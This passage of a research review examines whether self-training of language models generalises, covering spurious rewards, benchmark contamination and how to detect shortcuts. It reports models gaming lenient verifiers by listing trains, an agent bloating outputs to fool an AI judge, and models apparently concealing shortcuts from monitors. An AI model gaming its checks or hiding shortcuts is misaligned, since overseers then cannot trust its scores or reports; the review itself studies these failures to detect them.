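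The comparison still favours SFT in some ways. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a different model already trained on each task with RL, so the results don't show that SFT would work without RL. With the usual names, Llama reached only 43% on Sokoban after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning, so this run is a weak example of RL. Varied training also brings the test closer to the training data, because the model has already practised reading changed rules.

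Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. Ren's team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base with eight passes through about 20,000 long mathematics solutions from a larger model. Scores on several unfamiliar tasks fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's. By the end, accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming.

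This is almost the reverse of the early peak and later decline that Jin and colleagues saw with short card-game answers. A single comparison partway through training can therefore mislead in either direction. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from the same data and tended to copy the length of the reasoning but not its useful habits.

RL also typically uses several attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted for this difference in the amount of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8.

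SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL. With the same number of correct solutions as RL, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL's average. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers matched it, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps. SFT on a mixture of solutions, 90% from the RL-trained version of the model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

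Like the below-chance MathQA scores described earlier, some of these averages may reflect answer format as well as reasoning. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give on an exam with up to ten options per question. The model scored 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after one version of SFT.

### Checking the same rule twice

The card-game tests compare answers to different prompts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) went further by checking a single answer against two versions of a problem, so a difference between the two results can't come from one prompt being harder. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, where "isomorphic" means that the two versions have the same structure and differ only in the names of the objects.

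Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. Two answers fit these labels:

- a train is eastbound if it has a red car;
- train 0 is eastbound.

An ordinary verifier accepts both answers because both label every train correctly. The second answer is useless for any other train, and it doesn't give the requested pattern in the trains' attributes.

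The second check renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other attributes. Train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still picks out the same train, now called t1. The other answer refers to train 0, which no longer exists, so it leaves t1 unlabelled and fails.

Let V(H, T) be 1 if the rule H covers every eastbound train and no westbound train in problem T, and 0 otherwise. If T′ is the renamed problem, H is a shortcut when

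V(H, T) = 1 and V(H, T′) = 0.

Renaming the cars matters because some models listed individual cars instead of individual trains. In one problem, GPT-5 wrote a rule saying that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. This looks like a general rule, and it would have passed a test that renamed only the trains.

The method can miss a model that lists the eastbound trains by describing each one's attributes. A rule such as "It has a red car with a roof, or a blue car with three wheels, or..." could be such a list, yet it would pass both checks. The counts below therefore cover only one kind of shortcut, and a count of zero doesn't prove that a model found the intended rules. Testing each rule on newly generated trains would help to catch these lists.

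### Which models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 problems across 20 levels of difficulty. The last column gives accuracy under the stricter check, which uses renamed objects. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so the researchers had to assume which ones were trained with RLVR.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Solved, levels 16–20 |
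|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 | 0% and 2% |
| Eight models classed as not using RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

Shortcuts can change how models rank. On the hardest quarter of the problems, GPT-5 Nano solved 3% properly and used a shortcut to pass the ordinary verifier on another 74%. Its score under that verifier would be about 77%, well above GPT-5's 50%.

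Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20, although their table adds up to 41 and 459. GPT-5 Nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, but shortcuts also increased among the other models, from 4 in levels 1–10 to 128 in levels 11–20.

The number of shortcuts GPT-5 Mini used also rose with reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering. The paper reports 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in its table). Between low and high effort, the number of properly solved problems rose by about 250, three times the rise in shortcuts. Among the problems the model didn't solve, though, the share where it used a list instead of finding a rule rose from zero to about 10% and then 40%.

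All the models that produced shortcuts had RLVR training or presumably did, but this is limited evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the models also differ in size, developer and how much they write. Two OLMo models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always lead to them. OLMo-3.1, which had longer RLVR training than the otherwise similar OLMo-3 32B, produced 13 out of 1,000. This fits the idea that more RLVR training encourages shortcuts, but the number is small. The three Ministral models without RLVR also wrote valid logic only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass either check.

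### Changing only the verifier

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a model that had not yet gone through RLVR, on the train problems for about 500 steps. The setups were identical except that one copy received its reward from the ordinary verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the objects.

With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary reward and the reward under renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the other levelled off. By the end, they differed by about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming verifier, the difference stayed close to zero throughout.

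Since the runs differed only in the verifier, this result supports the claim that a lenient verifier can cause a model to learn shortcuts. The evidence covers one 7-billion-parameter model, one training pipeline and one family of problems, and the paper describes only one run with each verifier. It doesn't establish that GPT-5 Mini or GPT-5 Nano learned to list trains because of a lenient verifier. OpenAI may never have trained them on problems like these. If so, the habit would have had to carry over from other tasks.

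The result fits the earlier selection calculation, in which a shortcut spreads when it passes the verifier more often than real reasoning does. A correct list of trains always passes the ordinary check, however hard the rule is to find, but it never passes the renaming check, so training with that check does not favour it.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, is another case where a stricter verifier helped. During RL, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped this. Renaming objects is a neater remedy because a program can do it and the correct answer stays correct. It works best where answers are formal rules, since renaming the people in a word problem won't expose a model that reaches the right number by a bad method.

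Using the renaming check as the reward also makes it less useful as a test. A model trained on the check should pass it, so a small gap is no longer strong evidence that the model avoids other shortcuts. Researchers would then need a different check, such as new trains, to find out whether the model had switched to listing attributes.

### Why the two tests disagree about reinforcement learning

The most likely explanation is the difference between the verifiers. In the train problems, the ordinary verifier gives full marks to a model that lists the trains by copying their labels from the prompt. GeneralPoints has no equivalent shortcut, because a model earns the full reward only by finding an equation that uses the cards it is given.

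The GeneralPoints verifier is also imperfect. Face cards always count as 10 in training, so a model gets the same card values whether it follows the stated rule or ignores it. RL therefore puts little pressure on the model to replace rule-following with the shortcut. In the train task, by contrast, listing earns rewards that genuine attempts to solve the task would miss.

Chu and colleagues compared RL with SFT on a solver's answers, whereas Helff and colleagues, in their controlled experiment, compared two verifiers within RL. The two tests also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training, and neither group tested the explanation on both tasks.

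Swapping the conditions would test this explanation more directly. Researchers could use RL to train a model on GeneralPoints with a verifier that accepts any equation equal to 24, even if it uses the wrong cards. If the explanation is correct, the model should soon give answers such as 12 + 12 for every hand. Researchers could also fine-tune a model on its own train rules, keeping only those that pass the ordinary check. If lists became more common there too, the cause would be the verifier more than RL.

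## Fresh arithmetic problems when the benchmark was already in the training data

Generated puzzles, such as the card hands and the trains, have an advantage over published benchmarks because a model is unlikely to have been trained on the same ones. Benchmark problems and their solutions circulate online, so either may appear in the large amount of online text that a language model learns from before self-training begins. If so, the test is contaminated, and a rising score may reflect better recall instead of better reasoning.

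Qwen2.5 models had improved on a standard mathematics benchmark even when their rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems to investigate why.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

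| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answers | A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | 24.1 points |
| Random | Any response, with a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any response with an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

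Even if most of the rewarded solutions were right, that probably doesn't explain why random rewards worked. Because the rewards were random, most of the unrewarded solutions would be right too. GRPO scores solutions relative to one another, so the effects of reinforcing some right solutions and discouraging others should roughly cancel.

Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test problems, and one-shot reinforcement learning trains on a single problem. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models, and the one-shot method produced a 26-point gain on MATH-500. They often did not improve other model families. OLMo2-7B, for example, improved substantially only when trained with correct answers.

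Scores on two editions of the AIME competition gave an early hint of contamination. On the 2024 edition, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On the 2025 edition, whose problems are newer than all the models, rewards not based on true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so this is weak evidence on its own.

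### A low starting score

Some of the gain may not have required training. Wu and colleagues found that the same model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around a user's message, and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards had raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%, so it may have mostly undone the template's harm. Rewards based on correct answers raised the score to 78.5%, about 6 points above the untrained model's score without the template.

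Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few worked examples. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt, which shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt.

The template explains why the score had so much room to rise, but it doesn't show whether the model worked out its answers or recalled them.

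### Completing benchmark problems from memory

Wu and colleagues cut off the end of each problem and let the model continue. They measured how often it reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the full problem.

One prompt consisted only of "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

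The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Llama 3.1 8B, exact completion | Llama 3.1 8B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

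The last two sets came out after Qwen2.5, and the model couldn't complete any of their problems exactly. The contrast with the older sets is strong evidence that its training data included many of the older problems.

The answer scores are harder to interpret because a model can sometimes guess how a problem ends. Llama 3.1 8B is also a poor comparison, since it solved only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems. Its instruction-tuned version solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters, falling from 72.2% to 53.6%.

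A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination. Qwen3-14B-Base, from the next generation, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but the version with further training completed only 7.4%. The further training may have changed how the model continues a text without erasing the memorized problems.

### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator, called RandomCalculation, for arithmetic problems that the models could not have memorised. Like the generators in OMEGA, it controls difficulty, in this case through the number of operations:

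1. It starts with the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them.
2. To build an expression with n operations, it picks two shorter expressions that have n − 1 operations between them.
3. It joins them in random order with a randomly chosen +, −, × or ÷, which supplies the last operation.

The researchers made 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 operations. One problem with five operations is

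45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81².

The division inside the brackets gives 5, so the bracket equals 5 − 42,875 = −42,870, and the final answer is about 8,586.000365.

The problems are newer than Qwen2.5 and very unlikely to repeat earlier ones by chance, because six numbers and five operations allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations even with whole numbers alone. A model may remember single steps, such as 81² = 6,561, but it still has to combine them.

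Models rarely match such long decimals exactly, so an all-or-nothing reward would give them almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8,586 earns almost 1. An answer of 8,500 earns about 0.495, because it is far off in absolute terms but only 1% off in relative terms. The scores below are average rewards, so they don't show what share of problems the model solved.

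Wu and colleagues trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, with separate runs for five and ten operations.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily and passed the base model's best of 16 attempts |
| Random | Unstable, with at most small gains that faded at ten operations |
| Inverted (1 minus the correct reward) | Collapsed quickly |

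Only training with correct rewards reliably improved on the base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern, though even correct rewards didn't raise it above its own best-of-16 score.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because they trained separate models for MATH-500 and the fresh arithmetic test, using different problems and different forms of reward. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways other than being new to the model.

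Testing one trained model on both old and new problems is cleaner. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* with a Qwen model that Shao's team had trained on spurious rewards. Its accuracy rose sharply on MATH-500 but only marginally on LiveMathBench. But LiveMathBench is much harder for this model, so a smaller gain there would be unsurprising even without contamination.

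A published benchmark used as an out-of-distribution (OOD) test may already be in the model's pretraining data, even if researchers keep it out of the self-training data. The model can then answer the benchmark's problems by recall, a shortcut that fails on new problems. If the in-distribution and OOD benchmarks are both contaminated, recall can raise both scores together, which would normally suggest better reasoning.

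### Strengthening existing habits

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which reinforcement learning strengthens useful habits from pretraining. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. The solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

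By a rough calculation, the model's shift from words to code could explain about half of its gain. If its accuracy with each had stayed the same, the new mix would have scored about 59%, an increase of 10 points. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

The researchers also tested the effect of writing code directly, by making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of two Llama models by more than 20 points, so writing code helps only a model that does it well. But code can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions containing code.

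Memorisation and habit may both be involved. Some of Qwen's continuations of shortened problems contained code, so it may have memorised solutions as code. But Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate when they change the numbers in benchmark problems, which memorised answers can't explain.

Neither account by itself explains why random feedback would strengthen anything. One possible explanation is clipping, which limits how far GRPO moves a token's probability in one round of updates. With random rewards and a limit of 20%, clipping on average pushes a token that starts at 50% back down if it rises above 60% and back up if it falls below 40%. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so only the upward push remains. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, whether they belong to a habit or to a remembered answer.

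When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer brought consistent gains, although some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead explains the gains by the strength of the model, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that the 2025 paper considers the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and cites improvements in models outside the Qwen family.

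### Evidence from inside the model

Yan and colleagues looked for signs of recall in Qwen's internal workings. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. When Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the problem. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose.

Yan and colleagues next copied internal signals from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no comparable pattern. They could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the layers they had identified.

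This is good evidence that those neurons affect the gains. It is weaker evidence that the neurons retrieve memorised answers, because Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem the model had learned to solve by reasoning would also count as leaked.

### Random rewards on new problems

Random rewards can also work without contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, using copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training.

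For a copy saved at the end of the main pretraining stage, true-answer rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. For a copy saved slightly later, after training moved to more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

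Mao and colleagues also gave two copies the same solutions with the same random rewards, and the later copy gained more on average. This counts against explaining the gains only by the number of mistakes in the solutions, which was the same for both copies.

Memorised answers can't explain gains on new problems, but the model may not have learned any new arithmetic either. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training data contained no problems, so the model must have used abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have found a more reliable way to produce answers.

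*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination is well documented for Qwen on MATH-500 and probably contributes to the gains, but the OLMo results show that random rewards can also bring out abilities that carry over to new problems.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. Rewarding correct answers raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The difference only roughly measures what correct feedback adds, because the two kinds of training may improve the score in different ways. When correct answers were rewarded, for example, the share of solutions containing code rose at first but later fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

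### Detecting which problems a model trained on

Prompting a model with only part of a problem reveals text it remembers from pretraining. Reinforcement learning leaves a different trace, because the model trains on its own solutions and never has to reproduce the problem. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* that a model's solutions to a problem become more alike during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), especially if the problem is in the training set.

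Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, samples 32 solutions to a problem and compares every pair. The distance between two solutions is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The detector finds each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour, NN, and averages the k smallest of these distances, with k = 10:

score = (NN₍₁₎ + NN₍₂₎ + … + NN₍ₖ₎) / k.

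A low score means many solutions are nearly identical, which suggests the model trained on the problem. The method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders can use it even when a developer keeps the training data secret.

Zhang and colleagues measured the detection method's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it rates a random training problem as more suspicious than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.50. Over eight models, the method averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity, the next best method. Its AUC on individual models ranged from 0.57 to 0.80. Rewording the training problems had little effect, lowering the AUC for one model from 0.72 to 0.71.

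An AUC of 0.70 is too low to judge whether a single problem was in the training data. If the scores of seen and unseen problems follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the unseen problems would catch only about 30% of the seen ones. If a tenth of a benchmark had been in the training data, about three quarters of the flagged problems would be false alarms.

The detector is more useful for comparing groups. With 100 benchmark problems and 100 new ones, chance alone would almost never produce an AUC as high as 0.70. The two groups must be similar in difficulty and topic, though, because a model may also give nearly identical solutions to easy problems it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues' tests on four public models don't fully control for this, since most of their unseen problems came from hard competition sets. In more controlled tests on logic problems,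 the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

The detector also worked less well on GSM8K problems with stronger signs of contamination from pretraining. It is therefore least reliable on old benchmarks like GSM8K, where researchers most need a check, so newly written problems remain the safer test.

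## What the experiments share, and how far a gap proves a shortcut

Self-training raised accuracy on familiar problems in most of these experiments, but accuracy on the shifted, out-of-distribution (OOD) problems rose in some experiments and fell in others. The last column of the table gives the most likely cause other than a shortcut where OOD accuracy fell or lagged behind, and the most likely cause other than better reasoning where it rose.

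| Experiment | Training signal | Shift | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Li and Liu, SFT | Own solutions with right answers | GSM8K to MATH algebra | Up | Down | Heavy fine-tuning overwrote old skills |
| Wu, Li and Liu, DPO | Pairs of right and wrong solutions | GSM8K to MATH algebra | Up | Up | Better choice among answers the model could already give |
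| Yuan, Zhang and colleagues | Own solutions with right answers | GSM8K to SAT-Math and MAWPS | Up in two models, down in two | Down | Forgetting, answer format |
| Kim and colleagues | A teacher that sees the solution | Training problems to AIME24 | Varied | Down | Loss of the habit of checking |
| Qi and colleagues | The model's own judgements | More people in a puzzle | Up | Up | Better choice among answers the model could already give |
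| Lee and colleagues | Own answers, often filtered | Longer sums | Near perfect | Up | Longer sums became training data |
| Sun, Hu and colleagues | True answers | Harder, combined or new methods | Up | Up for harder problems, mostly flat otherwise | Weak individual skills, small tests |
| Chu and colleagues, RL | Equations a program accepts | Changed card values | Up | Slightly up | Recovery of an ability that fine-tuning had damaged |
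| Helff and colleagues | Rules a lenient verifier accepts | Renamed trains | Up | Up, then flat | Chance, with one run per verifier |
| Shao and colleagues; Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Random rewards | MATH-500 to fresh arithmetic | Up | Little lasting change | A prompt template that lowered the starting score |

How the training used the model's outputs seems to matter more than filtering by final answer, which doesn't explain the split because it appears in rows of both kinds. Three comparisons kept the problems and the shift the same, and in each one, changing the training affected how well the gains carried over. They compared SFT with DPO on GSM8K, self-distillation with GRPO on competition problems, and a lenient verifier with a strict one on the trains.

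The kind of shift probably matters too. OOD accuracy mostly rose when the test problems were larger versions of the training problems, with the same rules and answer format, and mostly fell when researchers switched to another benchmark. But these experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### When a gap is evidence for a shortcut

A gap supports a particular shortcut only if that shortcut predicts failure on these problems and the rival causes don't. Bayes' rule puts this as

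odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | shortcut) / P(result | rival causes).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a model relies on a certain shortcut, and self-training then lowers the model's OOD score. Assume, with invented numbers, that the score would fall 90% of the time if the model relies on the shortcut, and that other causes would lower it 60% of the time if it doesn't. The fall is then 1.5 times as likely with the shortcut as without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 2 and the probability to only 33%.

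Now suppose the researcher also looks at the wrong answers and finds that most are exactly the ones the shortcut would give. If this result occurs 80% of the time when the model uses the shortcut and 2% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 40. Starting again from 25%, the probability that the model uses the shortcut rises to 93%.

Few of the experiments report wrong answers in enough detail to show whether a model used a shortcut. Lin and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned Llama kept counting face cards as 10, and Helff and colleagues reported their models' lists of trains. The comparisons between mathematics benchmarks include only accuracy scores, so they are weaker evidence of a shortcut, even though some of the drops in accuracy are larger.

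### Controls for the rival causes

The most common alternative explanation for a gap is that the out-of-distribution problems are harder, and subtracting the base model's gap corrects for this only roughly. A better control uses two groups of problems that are equally long and equally hard, where the shortcut gives right answers in the first group and wrong answers in the second. Greater difficulty would lower both scores by about the same amount, while reliance on the shortcut would lower only the second. HANS has this design. Shin and colleagues' strings also allow it, since two strings of the same length can differ in whether the longest run crosses a join.

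A test can also lower scores just by looking strange. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Typos don't change the reasoning a question needs, but with typos in only 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model. To control for this effect, researchers can make an equally strange change that leaves the shortcut working. In the card game, for example, they could keep the old card values but state them in unfamiliar words. If accuracy fell as far as it does with new values, the wording would be the problem.

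To control for forgetting, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same problems for the same number of steps, but make the suspected shortcut useless for one of them. Both copies should forget roughly the same amount, so a difference between their OOD scores suggests that the shortcut is responsible. Helff and colleagues come close to this design in their experiment with two verifiers. An easier check is to test older skills that the shortcut could not affect. If scores on those skills fall just as far, forgetting is the simpler explanation. Averaging the trained model with the base model is a poor control, because it could raise the score either by restoring a forgotten skill or by weakening a shortcut.

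Researchers can control for answer format by scoring the mathematical result separately and giving the base model its best prompt. As a further check, they can train a model on random rewards.

Length limits are the easiest to check. Researchers can count the responses that ran out of tokens and repeat the test with a higher limit. Scoring only the finished responses is not a good substitute, because models are more likely to finish easy problems.

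### When a model passes with its shortcut intact

Conversely, a good OOD score doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is sound. A second OOD test can expose a shortcut that the first missed, but only if the two scores don't always rise and fall together.

Boglioni and colleagues examined this with eight language-inference datasets. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models of several sizes on either SNLI or MNLI, then used the other seven datasets, including HANS, as OOD tests. They measured all the scores at many checkpoints during training.

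Simply correlating two OOD scores would be misleading, because both tend to rise as the model gets better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used their fitted curves, one curve f_d for each OOD dataset d, to remove the part that ID accuracy predicts. The residual at checkpoint t is

e_d(t) = A_d(t) − f_d(A_ID(t)),

where A_d(t) is the accuracy on dataset d. A positive residual means the model did better on that dataset than its ID accuracy would suggest. The partial correlation between two datasets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals.

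As an invented example, suppose the residuals at three checkpoints are +4, −1 and −3 points on HANS and −3, 0 and +3 on PAWS. The correlation is about −0.97. When the model did better than expected on one dataset, it did worse than expected on the other, so a good result on HANS would give little reason to expect a good result on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the real residuals. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made no substantial difference.

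A model that scores higher on one out-of-distribution test may not do so on another. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B and OLMo 2 32B had similar final ID scores (96.1% and 98.0%). OPT led 76.8% to 60.7% on SciTail, which uses science questions, but OLMo 2 led 69.6% to 49.7% on PAWS.

These models learned from at most 128 labelled examples, not from their own outputs, so the study doesn't directly measure self-training. It covers one kind of task and no model above 32 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues' checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. Many scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing. Residuals around such scores are mostly noise, which could hide a real relationship.

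Still, it makes sense to use several shifts, each chosen to break a different suspected shortcut. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, for example, a test where the knights lie is more informative than a second test with more people.

### Tests on the reasoning text

Another approach measures how early in its written reasoning the model settles on its answer, which requires no second set of problems. A model that works out a solution should need most of that reasoning to get there, whereas one that copies a leaked answer can give it almost immediately.

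Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a test on this idea, called TRACE. For a mathematics problem, it works as follows:

1. Cut the model's chain of thought at several points, such as a quarter or half of the way through.
2. At each cut, make the model answer at once, and sample five answers.
3. Record the share of those answers that would earn the reward.
4. Plot that share against the fraction of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

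Suppose we cut the reasoning off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that copies the answer might earn rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, which gives an area under the curve of about 0.93. A model that depends on its reasoning might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.33. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area exceeds the model's average before reinforcement learning.

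The researchers planted shortcuts so that they would know what to look for. In one mathematics setting, the hint was the problem's ID number, which was the correct answer. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. A response counted as a shortcut if it earned the reward only because of the planted flaw. To check this, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one or marked the answer with a sound verifier.

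They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had trained with hints on every problem, TRACE scored close to 1 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming. A larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in programming.

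TRACE needs a verifier to score the early answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid this by measuring how firmly the model has committed to any answer, right or wrong. After each step of reasoning, they make the model begin its answer and look at the probabilities it gives to the next token:

confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. This is the negative of the entropy, so a value near zero means the model is nearly certain. If one token has 90% and another 10%, the confidence is about −0.33. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is about −2.30. The method, called ConfLens, then takes the area under the confidence curve, so high confidence early on counts as a sign of a shortcut.

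These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the first setting, the prompt states that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value. The text monitor was GPT-4o.

| Planted shortcut | Text monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, faulty verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
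| Code, open hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, disguised hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty verifier | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

ConfLens and TRACE both did well on the mathematics shortcuts that the model had learned in training, but much worse with open hints in code. For comparison, if half of the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would score 0.67. ConfLens was about 11 times faster than TRACE in mathematics and 18 times faster in code, because it doesn't have to sample several answers at each step.

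Asking the models about their confidence worked badly. They usually reported lower confidence when they had taken a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues see this as a form of concealment, but a model might also have real doubts about an answer it hasn't worked out.

Early commitment doesn't prove a shortcut either, because a capable model may reach the answer to an easy problem immediately and then write out the steps anyway. Wang and colleagues also found that models relied less on their written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions or knights-and-knaves puzzles, where they can guess from a short list of possible answers. A test for early commitment could also miss a slow shortcut, since a model that follows the wrong rule for 20 steps may not commit to an answer until the end.

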